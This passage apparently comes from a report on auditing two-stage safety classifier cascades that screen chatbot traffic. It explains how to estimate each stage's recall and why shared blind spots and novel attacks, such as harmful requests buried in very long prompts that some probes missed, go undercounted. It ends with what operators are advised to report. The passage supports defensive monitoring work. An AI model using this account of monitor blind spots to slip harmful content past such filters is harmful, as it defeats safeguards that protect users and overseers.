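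Harm that the first stage confidently scores as safe is hard to count with any of these methods. The audit of 99,000 exchanges finds, on average, 1.2 of the 15 harmful ones that score far below the threshold. About 30% of the time it finds none of them, and the estimate then leaves them out entirely. New kinds of attack are equally hard to count if the first stage scores them like ordinary traffic, as with the requests buried in very long prompts that some of the Gemini probes missed.

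### Using the second stage as an auditor

The operator can also run the second stage on a random sample of the traffic that the first stage passed, and have people label only what the second stage flags. OpenAI similarly sends its AI reviewer a random 5% of the agent activity that its probes don't flag.

In the example, a 5% slice contains 47,500 exchanges, of which 2.5 are harmful on average. If the two stages' errors are independent, the second stage would flag about two of the harmful exchanges and 475 harmless ones, so people would label fewer than 500 exchanges instead of 47,500. The extra second-stage checks would raise the cascade's total compute by 68%. A 1% slice would raise it by only 14%, and the harmful exchanges found could be pooled over time if the traffic and both classifiers stay the same.

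This audit can find only harm that the second stage detects. Suppose both stages miss 40 of the 50 harmful exchanges that passed. If the operator runs the second stage on all passed traffic, it finds the other 10. The operator might know that the second stage catches 90% of harm in general, divide 10 by 0.9, and estimate that 11 harmful exchanges passed. That would put first-stage recall at 98.9%, when it is really 95%. The correction is valid only if the second stage catches the first stage's misses at the same rate as other harm, but here it catches only 20% of them.

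A larger slice would make the estimate more precise, but it would still leave out the errors that both stages share. To find those, people have to label some passed exchanges that the second stage didn't flag, or the operator has to check the slice with a model that makes different mistakes. People could also label everything the second stage flags in the slice, plus a random sample of the rest. The estimate for the rest would be as imprecise as in any other random audit of the same size, but it would cover shared errors.

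Operators can also send known attacks through the cascade and record what each stage does. With 1,000 such attacks and a first-stage recall of 95%, the estimate of that recall would be accurate to within about 1.4 percentage points. Operators don't have to search through harmless traffic, but this method measures recall only on the kinds of attack they already know about.

### What an operator should report

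Readers can use a few figures to work out most of what matters about a cascade with a one-sided gate. The values below come from the worked example, with the random audit of 190,000 exchanges.

| Figure | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Escalation rate on live traffic | 5% |
| First-stage recall, with its confidence interval | 95% (91% to 97.5%) |
| Second-stage recall on escalated harm | 90% |
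| Harmless exchanges blocked | about 491, or 0.05% of harmless traffic |
| Audit of passed traffic | 190,000 labels, chosen at random, 10 harmful |

The operator should report the recall of each stage because cascades with the same overall recall can need different fixes. A cascade with stage recalls of 95% and 90% has the same overall recall as one with 90% and 95%, but improving the second stage could raise overall recall to at most 95% in the first cascade and 90% in the second. The operator should also report the audit's size, since finding no harmful cases in 1,000 labels is weak evidence that few get through, and finding none in 100,000 is much stronger. If the operator didn't sample at random, the report should also give the number of labels and the number of harmful cases found in each stratum.

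A filter can be highly accurate and still miss most harmful cases, so accuracy can't replace these figures. Wei and colleagues built a simple filter that removed news-site comments containing any of ten keywords. It was almost 95% accurate but caught only 33% of the toxic comments. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation, but it doesn't define accuracy. Wei and colleagues argue that regulators should interpret it as precision and recall.

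They also show that the answer depends on which content the operator counts. A platform could measure recall on all visible content or only on posts that users have reported. Reports would be a particularly poor basis for a chatbot, since someone who deliberately gets harmful help is unlikely to report it.

The developers' publications do not include all the figures needed to complete the table. *Constitutional Classifiers++* does not report recall on live traffic for Anthropic's production cascade, and OpenAI does not report an escalation rate or the recall of each tier.
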